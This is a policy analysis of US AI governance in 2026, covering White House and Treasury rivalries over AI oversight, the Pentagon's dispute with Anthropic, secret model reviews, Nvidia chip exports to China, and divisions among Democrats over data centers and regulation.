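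Much of this work was formally the responsibility of the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, whose office Congress created in 2021 to coordinate cybersecurity policy across the government. But Cairncross, a former Republican National Committee executive, had told senators that he lacked a technical background, and his office had only about 85 employees. *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (Frazier, 2026) cited a Politico report that Bessent pushed for an executive order because he thought Cairncross was moving too slowly. Unnamed sources told Axios that Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved. A White House spokesperson said the two men were working closely together.

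Frazier finds Cairncross's reported reluctance hard to explain. At his confirmation, Cairncross had called for "robust information exchange" between government and industry, and the draft order would have increased it. He may have been protecting his own role, since the order gave the Treasury a job his office might have expected.

Sacks had been out of his post for eight weeks when he reportedly persuaded Trump to put off signing the order on May 21. Neither Bessent nor Cairncross had advance notice that Trump would postpone it. According to Frazier, who calls this way of making policy "Governance by Phone Call," Sacks argued that AI companies were already showing their models to the government voluntarily, and that the order might slow American developers while their lead over China was narrow.

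This is the best evidence that access to Trump can matter more than an office. Sacks didn't stop the order, though, and Trump signed a milder version on June 2. CSIS concluded that "accelerationists," who want AI to develop as fast as possible, still controlled policy. But Bessent also got much of what he wanted. The Treasury would run a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute patches.

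The order gave Wiles a role in deciding which models the government should see early. CSIS took this as a sign that the White House valued political judgment over technical expertise. The choice could also have been practical, because a chief of staff can end an argument between departments and a cyber director often can't. Frazier wants Congress to give the cyber director "primary responsibility" for cyber strategy, as it did for the US trade representative on trade policy. That might make the departments cooperate, but Trump could still take advice by phone.

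The agencies with technical responsibilities were also short of staff. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, noted that the Treasury, the National Security Agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would design the classified tests of AI models. CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. Nextgov/FCW's *Top White House cyber policy official to soon depart* (2026) cited two unnamed people in May as saying that one of Cairncross's senior policy officials was leaving. His head of policy, Thomas Lind, left in June and joined OpenAI in October, according to Axios.

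Biosecurity had the same problem. Former officials, speaking anonymously, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that at times nobody at the White House worked on it full-time.

### Two disputes with Anthropic

The administration's treatment of Anthropic depended heavily on which department was dealing with the company.

| Official | Source of power | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Pete Hegseth, defense secretary | Military contracts | Openly hostile to Anthropic |
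| Emil Michael, Pentagon technology chief | Military research | Wary of rules that could slow AI or reduce competition |
| Scott Bessent, treasury secretary | Trump's trust, ties to banks | Some oversight; willing to deal with Anthropic |
| Susie Wiles, chief of staff until November | Control of the White House process | Some oversight; helped reopen talks with Anthropic |
| Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary | Export licenses, the federal testing center | Put export controls on Anthropic's models |
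| Sean Cairncross, cyber director until November | A small coordinating office | Slower to act than Bessent wanted; opposed to overregulation |

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over who decides how the military uses AI. Anthropic wanted assurances that the government wouldn't use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

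Both sides had a serious argument. A military can't easily depend on a supplier that might object to a lawful operation or alter its product during a war. But the Pentagon could have solved that by buying from another company. Calling an American company a security risk does much more damage than switching suppliers, and other companies may conclude that negotiating is dangerous.

The courts split over similar questions. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation 2 to 1, accepting that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. That ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

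In June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, raised concerns with Bessent about the safety of Anthropic's models. Less than two weeks after Trump signed his order, Commerce Secretary Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter imposing export controls, and the company took down Mythos and another model, Fable.

Export controls can also affect American customers. US rules can count giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. A company that can't reliably check every user's nationality may have to cut off everyone, which probably explains why both models became unavailable.

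Axios reported that Lutnick had in effect created a licensing regime that could later extend to other AI companies. Sacks had feared that voluntary testing would lead to such a regime, and Trump's order had ruled out licensing. But Lutnick didn't need the order, because export controls rest on a separate law that already gave him the power to act. The tech right had won the argument over the order's wording but then lost to Lutnick, at least for a time.

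Lutnick was an unlikely person to do this, since he had complained about regulation when he renamed the AI Safety Institute. Unnamed sources told Axios that he had been out of favor for straying from the administration's message in television interviews. After the letter, a senior official said, "He's fixing a problem. He's not being a problem." He soon led talks on the sidelines of the G7 summit about foreign access to advanced models.

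The controls were an emergency measure against one company, and Lutnick didn't turn them into a general rule. Cairncross and Chris Fall, who then ran Commerce's testing center, held technical meetings to work through the dispute. Anthropic was releasing new versions of both models by November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

The departments' aims were hard to reconcile. The Pentagon was treating Anthropic as a supply chain risk while other federal agencies were rushing to get access to Mythos, according to CSIS. An unnamed source told Axios that Bessent was "the more reasonable actor" compared with Hegseth. The remark sounds like it came from Bessent's side, but the two departments' conduct supports it.

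### Reviews behind closed doors

Commerce's voluntary review of new models was the more lasting form of oversight. Bessent and Wiles privately encouraged it, according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026). Curi's unnamed sources said Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all put top models through the review by October.

The reviews built on the testing agreements that most leading developers already had with CAISI, Commerce's testing center. A company that takes part gets an early warning about dangerous abilities and may avoid a confrontation like Anthropic's. But participation is voluntary, so the company that most needs a review can refuse one. Lutnick's letter may have made refusing less attractive, although it wasn't part of the review process.

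The testing center was small and unstable. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News. Commerce hired a director in April and fired him within days, before Fall took over. The administration also renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence."

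Control over the center was moving toward the White House. *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), a Reuters summary of a report by The Information, cites an unnamed senior Commerce official as saying that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross around April to help manage the center. By October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. The November report that the center's staff were already informally answering to the White House came from two unnamed former officials.

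Critics fear that political aides will alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to Trump could bring the center more attention and money. The second argument deserves some weight, because technical offices have had little influence without Trump's backing. But the center no longer publishes its reports, so outsiders would struggle to notice if anyone softened one.

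The rules for the reviews are also secret. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that officials were agreeing on unpublished safety measures with companies, a strategy lawmakers called "ad-hoc." The White House finalized its testing framework that month but didn't release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But Cairncross's office later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

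There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A published hacking test could help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass it. Those reasons don't obviously apply to the basic rules, such as which models qualify and what officials do when one fails.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump spoke about AI much more in the fall of 2026, after AI agents hacked into computer systems in a series of incidents. On September 14 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Five days later he promised an "AI Force" and a new AI czar. Two days after that, the White House still hadn't explained whether the force was a branch of the military or just a title (Stanciuc, *The White House will not say what Trump’s AI Force is*, 2026).

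On September 22, Trump was still dismissing doomsday warnings and citing the race with China, according to Johnson's *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation* (2026). A week later he asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing." That day the White House released an executive order on "super intelligence" and a voluntary safety accord, which SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed. At the event, Vice President JD Vance praised working with companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).

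Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reported on October 4 that the task force would include Vance and Bessent. Clayton, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, co-chairs it with Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office and was previously managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, noted that Clayton would now lead discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, an unusual assignment for an intelligence chief.

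The task force has 120 days, so it should finish in late January or early February 2027. Its hardest job may be reconciling the administration's camps. Curi places Bessent and Wiles in the camp that favored some oversight. Sacks and Michael are in the other, worried that safety rules would slow development and protect the leading companies from competition. Clayton has some relevant experience because he already coordinates intelligence agencies that are protective of their authority. But better coordination can't resolve the disagreement between Bessent and Michael over what the policy should be.

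Kupor denied that there was any "daylight" between Trump and his officials. He told Curi on the record that writing rules for AI now would assume "a static set of knowledge" and have unintended consequences. This is a good objection to a law that lists technical tests in detail, but a much weaker one to a law that lets an agency update the technical details, as Biden's order did.

Kupor's alternative is for outside auditors to check the companies and report directly to their boards. He and other officials believe securities law would give such audits some force. A company that received a damning audit and still told investors its model was safe could face lawsuits. However, securities law protects investors from being misled, so it doesn't require a company to stop building a dangerous product as long as the company is honest about the danger.

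Trump's task force also had gaps in expertise. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that CISA, which helps defend federal networks and critical infrastructure, had no visible part in it. Trump separately asked his science and technology council for a report on AI's risks. Sacks co-chairs that council, and some of its members run or invest in AI companies. Those members know the subject well, but they would also bear the costs of any strict rules that resulted from the report.

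On December 3 the task force's chairs and the six companies set deadlines for four of the accord's goals. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, reported that the companies have until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors. The deadlines will make failure easier to see, but the accord is nonbinding, so a company that misses one faces embarrassment at most.

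Trump's language had softened a little by then. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails," provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation," as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). He now admitted some of the danger he had earlier denied, but his policy still relied on voluntary measures. Sacks's side could accept this position more easily than Bessent's could, though Bessent had won only voluntary measures from Trump.

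### Miller replaces Wiles

On November 6, three days after the midterm elections, Trump made Stephen Miller his chief of staff (White House, *President Trump Names Stephen Miller as 33rd White House Chief of Staff*, 2026). *Stephen Miller replaces Susie Wiles as Trump's White House chief of staff* (Kim, Associated Press, 2026) called him a "combative bulldog" for Trump's America First agenda. The immediate effect on AI policy was that Bessent lost Wiles, his most important ally in the White House.

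Cairncross also left within two weeks. Axios at first described his departure as amicable. Two unnamed sources said he didn't want to serve another two years and was leaving early so that the Senate could confirm a successor before Democrats took over. Two unnamed White House officials then told Axios that Miller had pushed him out, and one said he lacked strong cyber credentials. Hanson (2026) collected these conflicting accounts in *Trump replaces cyber chief after week of Tech Chaos*, along with a Fox Business report that Trump's team had fired him.

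The stories could both be partly true, since Cairncross may have been ready to leave while his boss also wanted him gone. If Miller did force the change, the old complaint about credentials doesn't show that he sides with Bessent or Sacks on regulation. Cairncross had warned against overregulating AI only weeks earlier, according to Starks's *National cyber director* (2026), so removing him was not a victory for people who want fewer rules.

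Trump has chosen Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer and a former head of information security at Unilever, to succeed Cairncross as cyber director. She has the technical background that Cairncross lacked. On November 20, Matishak (2026) reported in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership* that Davies was already acting director. But by November 24 Clayton had the acting job, according to Sabin (2026) in *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment*.

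In December The Information reported that the White House was trying to fill a "void" in AI and cyber policy after the staff upheavals. Wiles had distributed the work among departments, and the new chief of staff had to rebuild that arrangement or give the job to someone else. Clayton is the obvious candidate because he now leads the intelligence agencies, the AI task force and, temporarily, the cyber office.

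A former CISA official told Sabin that Clayton's new role could concentrate more authority in the White House. Another former CISA official thought the administration would partly "cede the narrative back to the companies." Both could happen, because Clayton, with three jobs, may have a great deal of authority and still depend on the companies for technical knowledge. A senior administration official said Clayton would give up the cyber post once the Senate confirmed Davies.

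That could take a while, because the Senate has little time before January and Davies will need Democratic votes after that. Thom Tillis, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, have already said they would place holds on Trump's nominee to run CISA, the Palantir executive Mike LoSapio, after LoSapio refused to say who won the 2020 election.

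## Why do Republicans disagree about selling AI chips to China?

In December 2026, Senate Republicans were quarreling with Trump's officials over chip sales to China as well as nominees. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reported that the Republican-controlled Senate Banking Committee had authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Lutnick in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on December 17. Senators want him to explain why his department let Nvidia sell advanced AI chips to China. Sacks and others on the tech right had wanted those sales, and China hawks had spent more than a year trying to stop them.

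### What the chips do and how a license works

Training an AI model consists mostly of multiplying very large tables of numbers. Nvidia's chips do thousands of these calculations at once, and developers link tens of thousands of chips together to finish training in months. They need more chips to run the model for customers. A lab that is short of chips can train fewer models and try fewer ideas, however good its researchers are. China has many good researchers, but its factories can't yet make chips as good as the best foreign ones, partly because the United States and its allies restrict sales of the machines that make them.

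Companies can export a chip that requires a license if the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, approves the sale. The exporter's application names the chip, the quantity and the buyer. After consulting other departments, the bureau can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. If officials presume that they should refuse, companies can sell almost nothing, but if they judge case by case, sales depend on what the president wants. An administration can switch between these policies without asking Congress.

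### Dependence or denial

Nvidia's Jensen Huang argues that restrictions could help Huawei, China's leading AI chip company, build a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Developers write their programs with Nvidia's software tools, and switching to another company's chips takes time and money. If Chinese developers stay with Nvidia, Huawei loses revenue and feedback that would help it improve, and it has less to offer other countries. Sacks made a similar argument from the White House. Lutnick told CNBC in July 2025 that the aim was to get Chinese developers hooked on American technology.

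Republican hawks think selling AI chips to China gives a rival what it most needs. They argue that a chip sold today adds to China's computing power immediately, while the dependence it is supposed to create is uncertain. Their leaders in Congress include Senator Jim Banks of Indiana and two House chairmen, Brian Mast of the Foreign Affairs Committee and John Moolenaar of the select committee on China. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also says the United States shouldn't sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment. Both he and Jensen Huang of Nvidia have a commercial interest in the policy, since Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and Nvidia wants to sell to them.

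Almost no one in this debate wants to sell China the best chips. The case for sales depends on there being a chip good enough to keep Chinese customers away from Huawei but too weak to help Chinese labs catch up with American ones. Hawks doubt that such a chip exists, because Chinese labs would buy it for the help it gave them. China's dependence on American chips is also hard to use as leverage, because the United States must be willing to cut off supplies, and every threat to do so gives the Chinese government another reason to support Huawei.

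But denying China chips, as the hawks want, also gives Beijing a reason to build up Huawei. If Huawei would otherwise have stayed weak, denial now could create a stronger competitor in ten years. The choice depends partly on when AI will matter most. Someone who expects the next few years to settle the race should favor denial, while someone who expects a long commercial contest has more reason to worry about Huawei.

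### Three reversals in a year

Biden began restricting AI chip exports to China in 2022, and Nvidia and AMD redesigned some products to stay within the limits. In January 2025, days before leaving office, his administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which also covered the rest of the world. Close allies could buy freely, China remained cut off, and most other countries faced caps meant to stop chips from reaching China through them. In May 2025, just before most of the rule was due to take effect, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. Officials argued that the caps insulted friendly countries and would push them toward Chinese suppliers. Rescinding the rule caused less trouble among Republicans than later decisions did, since it didn't directly allow any sales to China.

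In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a license to sell China the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with Biden's export limits, and sales stopped. In July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied Trump, officials promised to grant the licenses. In August Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from sales of such chips to China. Chinese regulators then questioned the H20's security and discouraged companies from buying it.

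In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could ship the H200 to "approved customers in China" if the government received 25 percent of sales, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The H200's peak computing speed is more than six times the H20's. In January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the administration arranged to collect its share as a tariff when the chips, which are made in Taiwan, passed through the United States for testing.

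The revenue share let Trump present the policy as a good deal for taxpayers, but it doesn't address the hawks' objection, because a Chinese laboratory can do as much with an H200 whether or not the Treasury took a quarter of the price. The revenue share also gives the government a financial reason to approve sales that it is supposed to judge on security grounds.

### How many chips reached China?

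On November 19, 2026, Mast's committee voted to publish the licensing records. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and the bureau approved more than 879,000 from December 2025 through May 2026, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, took the roughly one-in-four approval rate as a sign that officials weren't approving everything. That isn't strong evidence that they were careful, because a company that expects cuts can ask for more than it needs. The list of buyers is better evidence. Inquisitr lists 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD, which adds up to 272,000, or about 31 percent of the total. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026)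 noted that all four companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, though the Pentagon added some buyers only after Commerce had approved their licenses.

Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as low in every application. Yet Nvidia's applications named two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, that Mast called suspected smuggling fronts. The New York Times reported that their offices were empty.

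However, EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) pointed out that the entries were marked "Approved, not shipped." Nvidia later shipped some chips, since it reported $2.4 billion in quarterly revenue from sales of H200s and related chips in China. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips in the quarter, less than a tenth of the number approved. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

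Industry analyst Patrick Moorhead blamed the low sales on the Chinese government, which hadn't authorized the imports. This seriously weakens the dependence theory. Sacks himself said in December 2025 that China was rejecting the H200 because it wanted to be independent in semiconductors. If so, the Chinese government decides how dependent its companies become, and it can let in just enough American chips to cover a shortage while Huawei expands.

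Figures on Chinese production give the hawks some support. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. His bureau then approved more than four times as many American chips for sale to China in six months. Huawei has had time to expand since Kessler's estimate, and counting chips ignores differences in quality, but delivering that many would have added a lot to the supply China could make itself.

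Smuggling is harder to measure because successful smugglers leave few records. Huang said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. But on December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He maintained that Nvidia had followed the rules. Smuggling suggests that Huawei's chips aren't yet good enough to replace Nvidia's, since people don't usually smuggle things that are easy to replace. A supporter of sales could also argue that it shows the controls achieve little.

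Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips in data centers abroad without smuggling anything. On November 16, Commerce issued a rule to stop this. The bureau said the rule had been "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Lutnick's department was in effect publicly acknowledging that other officials had taken over a decision it would normally make. Days earlier, Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) had reported that senior White House officials were discussing whether to push Lutnick out.

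### Large majorities and few laws

Democrats and Republican hawks began working together on chip bills well before the scandal over Huang.

| Bill | What it would do | Main sponsors | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Give American buyers first claim on advanced chips | Banks (R), Elizabeth Warren (D) | In the Senate's 2025 defense bill, but not the final version |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of the best chips; let Congress review others | Mast (R), Banks (R) | House committee approved it 42 to 2; in the December 2026 defense bill |
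| Chip Security Act | Track chips after export | Tom Cotton (R), Bill Huizenga (R), Bill Foster (D) | Tracking rules in the December 2026 defense bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Let Commerce control rentals of chips abroad | Mike Lawler (R) | House passed it 369 to 22; a related requirement is in the defense bill |

The Senate voted 77 to 20 for its 2025 defense bill, which included the GAIN AI Act. But leaders of the two chambers negotiate the final text and can drop a provision that only one chamber has passed. Nvidia lobbied to remove the act, with White House backing, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which drew on Bloomberg's reporting. The negotiators left the act out, and within days Trump announced the H200 decision.

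Mast's committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. Sacks and several pro-Trump commentators attacked the bill, and some argued that it would take power away from the president. Despite the committee's approval, the Speaker didn't have to schedule a vote of the whole House. In the Senate, export controls belong to the Banking Committee, whose Republican chairman, Tim Scott, hadn't endorsed the chip bills. Even if both chambers passed them, Trump could veto them. Opponents could therefore block the bills despite losing nearly every recorded vote, as long as they had the president and a few leaders on their side.

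In July 2026 the hawks went back to the defense bill, and Banks got his AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Huang's affair became public four months later, so the scandal can't explain why the measure was included. But the earlier GAIN AI Act shows that the measure might not have stayed in the bill.

The affair made the case for selling chips to China much harder to defend. The woman had been an executive at Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer in Singapore that the US government suspects of helping China get restricted chips. Moolenaar said that Huang had been among the strongest opponents of export controls and that the affair "shines a whole new light on that discussion" (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*). It is fair to investigate Huang over this, but the affair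 doesn't refute his argument about Huawei, which other people made for their own reasons.

Republicans had also just lost the midterms. Don Bacon, a retiring Nebraska representative, said the loss had made the party reconsider whether Congress had been a rubber stamp for Trump, according to *Republicans Press for Answers on China, Nvidia and National Security* (2026). He wanted to know whether Lutnick had personally approved the sales.

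Scott first endorsed the chip measures on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. At that day's hearing with Huang, Scott said of chip sales to China, "that door must be slammed shut." Banks complained that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting his earlier bill and that Huang now said he supported it.

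The two parties still disagreed about whom to blame. Scott asked in his opening statement whether companies could be trusted with sensitive technology. Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, also attacked Huang's "friends in the Trump administration", according to Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. Majority Leader John Thune supported an investigation but thought it wrong to make assumptions about how close Huang was to Trump. Republican hawks could criticize Nvidia and Lutnick fiercely without openly breaking with the president, who had telephoned Huang twice during Huang's brief absence from the company.

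Negotiators released the final defense bill on December 8, and both chambers still had to vote on it. The bill would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and require companies to track their chips, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). It also includes a softened version of the MATCH Act, which would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Trump could veto the whole bill over these measures, but Congress overrode his 2020 veto of the defense bill.

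The ban is narrower than the hawks' language suggests. Commerce already forbids sales of Blackwell chips to China, so the bill would mainly stop Trump from lifting that restriction, as he did with the H20 and the H200. Commerce could still license H200s case by case. Congress would have 30 days to block such a license, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress generally can't undo an executive decision without passing a measure the president can veto, so the hawks would probably need two-thirds of both chambers to stop a sale that Trump wanted.

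## What divides Democrats over AI?

Democrats have mostly joined Republican hawks in opposing advanced chip sales to China, but they disagree much more about domestic AI policy. Some want to halt data center construction until Congress passes strong rules, while others want the construction jobs for their own states. In California and New York, Democratic governors have vetoed or weakened AI safety bills that Democratic legislators wrote.

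### Progressives, centrists and safety legislators

Progressives think AI is making a few very rich people more powerful, and they want to slow its growth and share its profits. In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York proposed a nationwide moratorium on data centers. At a congressional hearing, Ocasio-Cortez held up jars of brown water from a Georgia county where Meta had built a data center, according to Axios' *Inside the Democratic resistance on AI*. The jars don't prove that the data center polluted the water. She asked Congress to investigate.

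Sanders also wants the federal government to take a 50 percent stake in the major AI companies. He argues that the public deserves a share because the companies built their models from people's books, art and social media posts. According to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026), he thinks the government could use its shares to block harmful decisions and spend the profits on Medicare, education or dividends. But a government that makes money from AI has a reason to let the companies grow. Sanders suggested that the president could nominate the public's board members, subject to Senate approval. Trump might therefore choose the first ones.

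Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, has his own plan to tax AI and a bill against algorithmic pricing. He and Sanders also want to ban superintelligence.

The New Democrat Coalition, a caucus of center-left House members, puts more weight on jobs and competition. Its July 2025 platform proposed tax credits for employers that retrain workers, money for apprenticeships and research, and a visa for start-up founders, according to Axios' *Moderate Dems roll out AI strategy* (2025). Representative Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, one of the party's most business-friendly members, says the country has to stay "ahead of our global competitors." Retraining helps if AI changes people's jobs, but not if too few jobs are left to train for. Centrists can answer that a construction halt would hurt workers too, because the work would go to another country.

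Scott Wiener, a California state senator, and Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman and former AI engineer, worry instead that the most advanced models could help someone kill many people, or could escape human control. Their bills placed requirements only on the largest developers and wouldn't have stopped any data centers.

Governors need jobs and tax revenue, which makes some of them cautious about regulation. When Jared Polis of Colorado signed a 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems, he said he had reservations and would prefer a national approach. He then pressed legislators to revise the law, and in 2025 they delayed it until June 2026. Gavin Newsom of California has even more reason to be cautious, because many leading AI companies are in his state and its budget relies heavily on income tax from wealthy residents.

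Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley in the House, doesn't fit neatly into any of these groups. He calls data centers largely "extractive," supports a wealth tax, and wants to hire a million Americans for public works and technical training to protect against automation. But Axios reported that he had not called for a moratorium, and in 2024 he opposed Wiener's safety bill.

Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts is closer to Sanders on corporate power. She wants to break up the largest technology companies and to tax AI companies and data centers. On China, though, she sides with Republican hawks such as Jim Banks, while Sanders puts more hope in a treaty.

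### Who is writing the party's plan?

On December 9, 2025, House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries announced a Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy. He chose Josh Gottheimer, Ted Lieu of California and Valerie Foushee of North Carolina as co-chairs. Zoe Lofgren of California and Frank Pallone of New Jersey joined them as the senior Democrats on two committees that handle AI bills. The commission would develop expertise "in partnership with the innovation community" and others (Lofgren's office, *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI*, 2025) and help write the party's legislative agenda (Gottheimer's office, *Gottheimer to Co-Chair New House Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

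Critics immediately objected to the panel's members. Shaw and Moore (2025), in *The Democrats’ New AI Panel Is Led by Big Tech Allies*, reported that Gottheimer held as much as tens of millions of dollars in technology stock. He had also helped introduce a bill that would let financial companies try out AI products under looser rules. Only one current House Democrat had received more money from the internet industry than Lofgren.

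In January, twelve advocacy groups asked Jeffries to appoint commission members with records of protecting consumers and workers. In a letter released by the Revolving Door Project (2026), they complained that Lofgren had sided with Google against AI safety legislation in California, and they quoted Gottheimer as saying that House Democrats "are not against federal preemption bills, if they have appropriate carve-outs." The American Prospect (2025) had already predicted that the commission would legitimize Republican efforts to override state laws. A Revolving Door Project employee wrote that article, so the two complaints aren't independent.

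Jeffries could hardly have left out Lofgren and Pallone, because their committees would have to approve many of the bills. He had more choice about whether to include Gottheimer.

Labor's allies in the House also tried to influence the commission. In March, the Congressional Labor Caucus (2026) urged it to include unions in its meetings and oppose preemption.

So far events have gone against the critics' prediction. In June the co-chairs of the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy rejected Representative Lori Trahan's bipartisan preemption draft the day she released it, saying in the *HOUSE AI COMMISSION JOINT STATEMENT ON PROPOSED DISCUSSION DRAFT ON AI* (2026) that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment." The AFL-CIO, the country's largest union federation, and the ACLU also opposed it. Lieu told Roll Call that the co-chairs weren't speaking for the party's leaders.

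Pallone changed his position more than anyone else. The American Prospect had faulted him for a 2022 bill that would have overridden state data protection laws, but in June 2026 he proposed his own nationwide data center moratorium. Ties to an industry may affect which arguments a politician finds convincing, but they don't reliably predict what he will do when unions and voters want the opposite.

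Goldstein (2026) found in *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party's AI Plan* that the commission's members had received unusually large support from AI-linked super PACs, executives and investors. Donors may have been trying to buy sympathetic rules, but they also give to politicians who already agree with them. The commission's proposals will be better evidence of whether the donations influenced it. Lieu promised to give Jeffries a framework by the end of 2026.

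### The moratorium in the primaries

Most Democrats in Congress disliked the data center moratorium that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed. *Data center moratorium a fault line in Dem primaries* (Portuondo, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner of Virginia called it "idiocy" and that Tim Kaine, Virginia's other senator, thought it would signal to foreign countries that the United States was giving up its lead. Left-wing challengers could use the issue against incumbents by asking whether they supported the moratorium, because the incumbents' answers were often unpopular.

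Progressives attack the AI industry's political money early in a race. If an industry group then supports their opponent, its spending seems to confirm the attack. Weigel (2026), in *Sanders-backed progressives try to make AI the new AIPAC*, traces this strategy to earlier campaigns against AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby. In March, Nida Allam nearly beat Foushee in North Carolina after an AI industry PAC had helped Foushee. But many people saw the race as a referendum on Gaza, so it's hard to tell how many votes AI changed.

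Challengers sometimes changed an incumbent's position without winning. In Indianapolis, they accused Representative André Carson of staying silent about a $500 million data center near homes and a daycare. Carson then said he supported a federal moratorium.

In Memphis, the site of a fight over data centers for Elon Musk's xAI, state representative Justin Pearson made a similar attack on Representative Steve Cohen. Cohen already supported a moratorium, so Pearson argued that Cohen wasn't taking the problem seriously enough. Voters never settled that argument, because redistricting split the Memphis area and Pearson's opponent in the August primary was state senator London Lamar (Schemmel 2026, *Squad-backed ‘Tennessee Three’ lawmaker wins House primary in newly redrawn district*). Pearson won the primary, but the new district was solidly Republican (Parks 2026, *Justin Pearson wins Democratic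 primary for Tennessee's redrawn 9th District*).

The moratorium also divided climate activists and labor unions, two of the party's traditional allies. In one Michigan House primary, William Lawrence, a co-founder of the climate group Sunrise Movement, devoted his first advertisement to stopping data centers. The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers endorsed his rival Matt Maasdam, who wanted regulation but no pause. The union says bans "eliminate good-paying union construction jobs."

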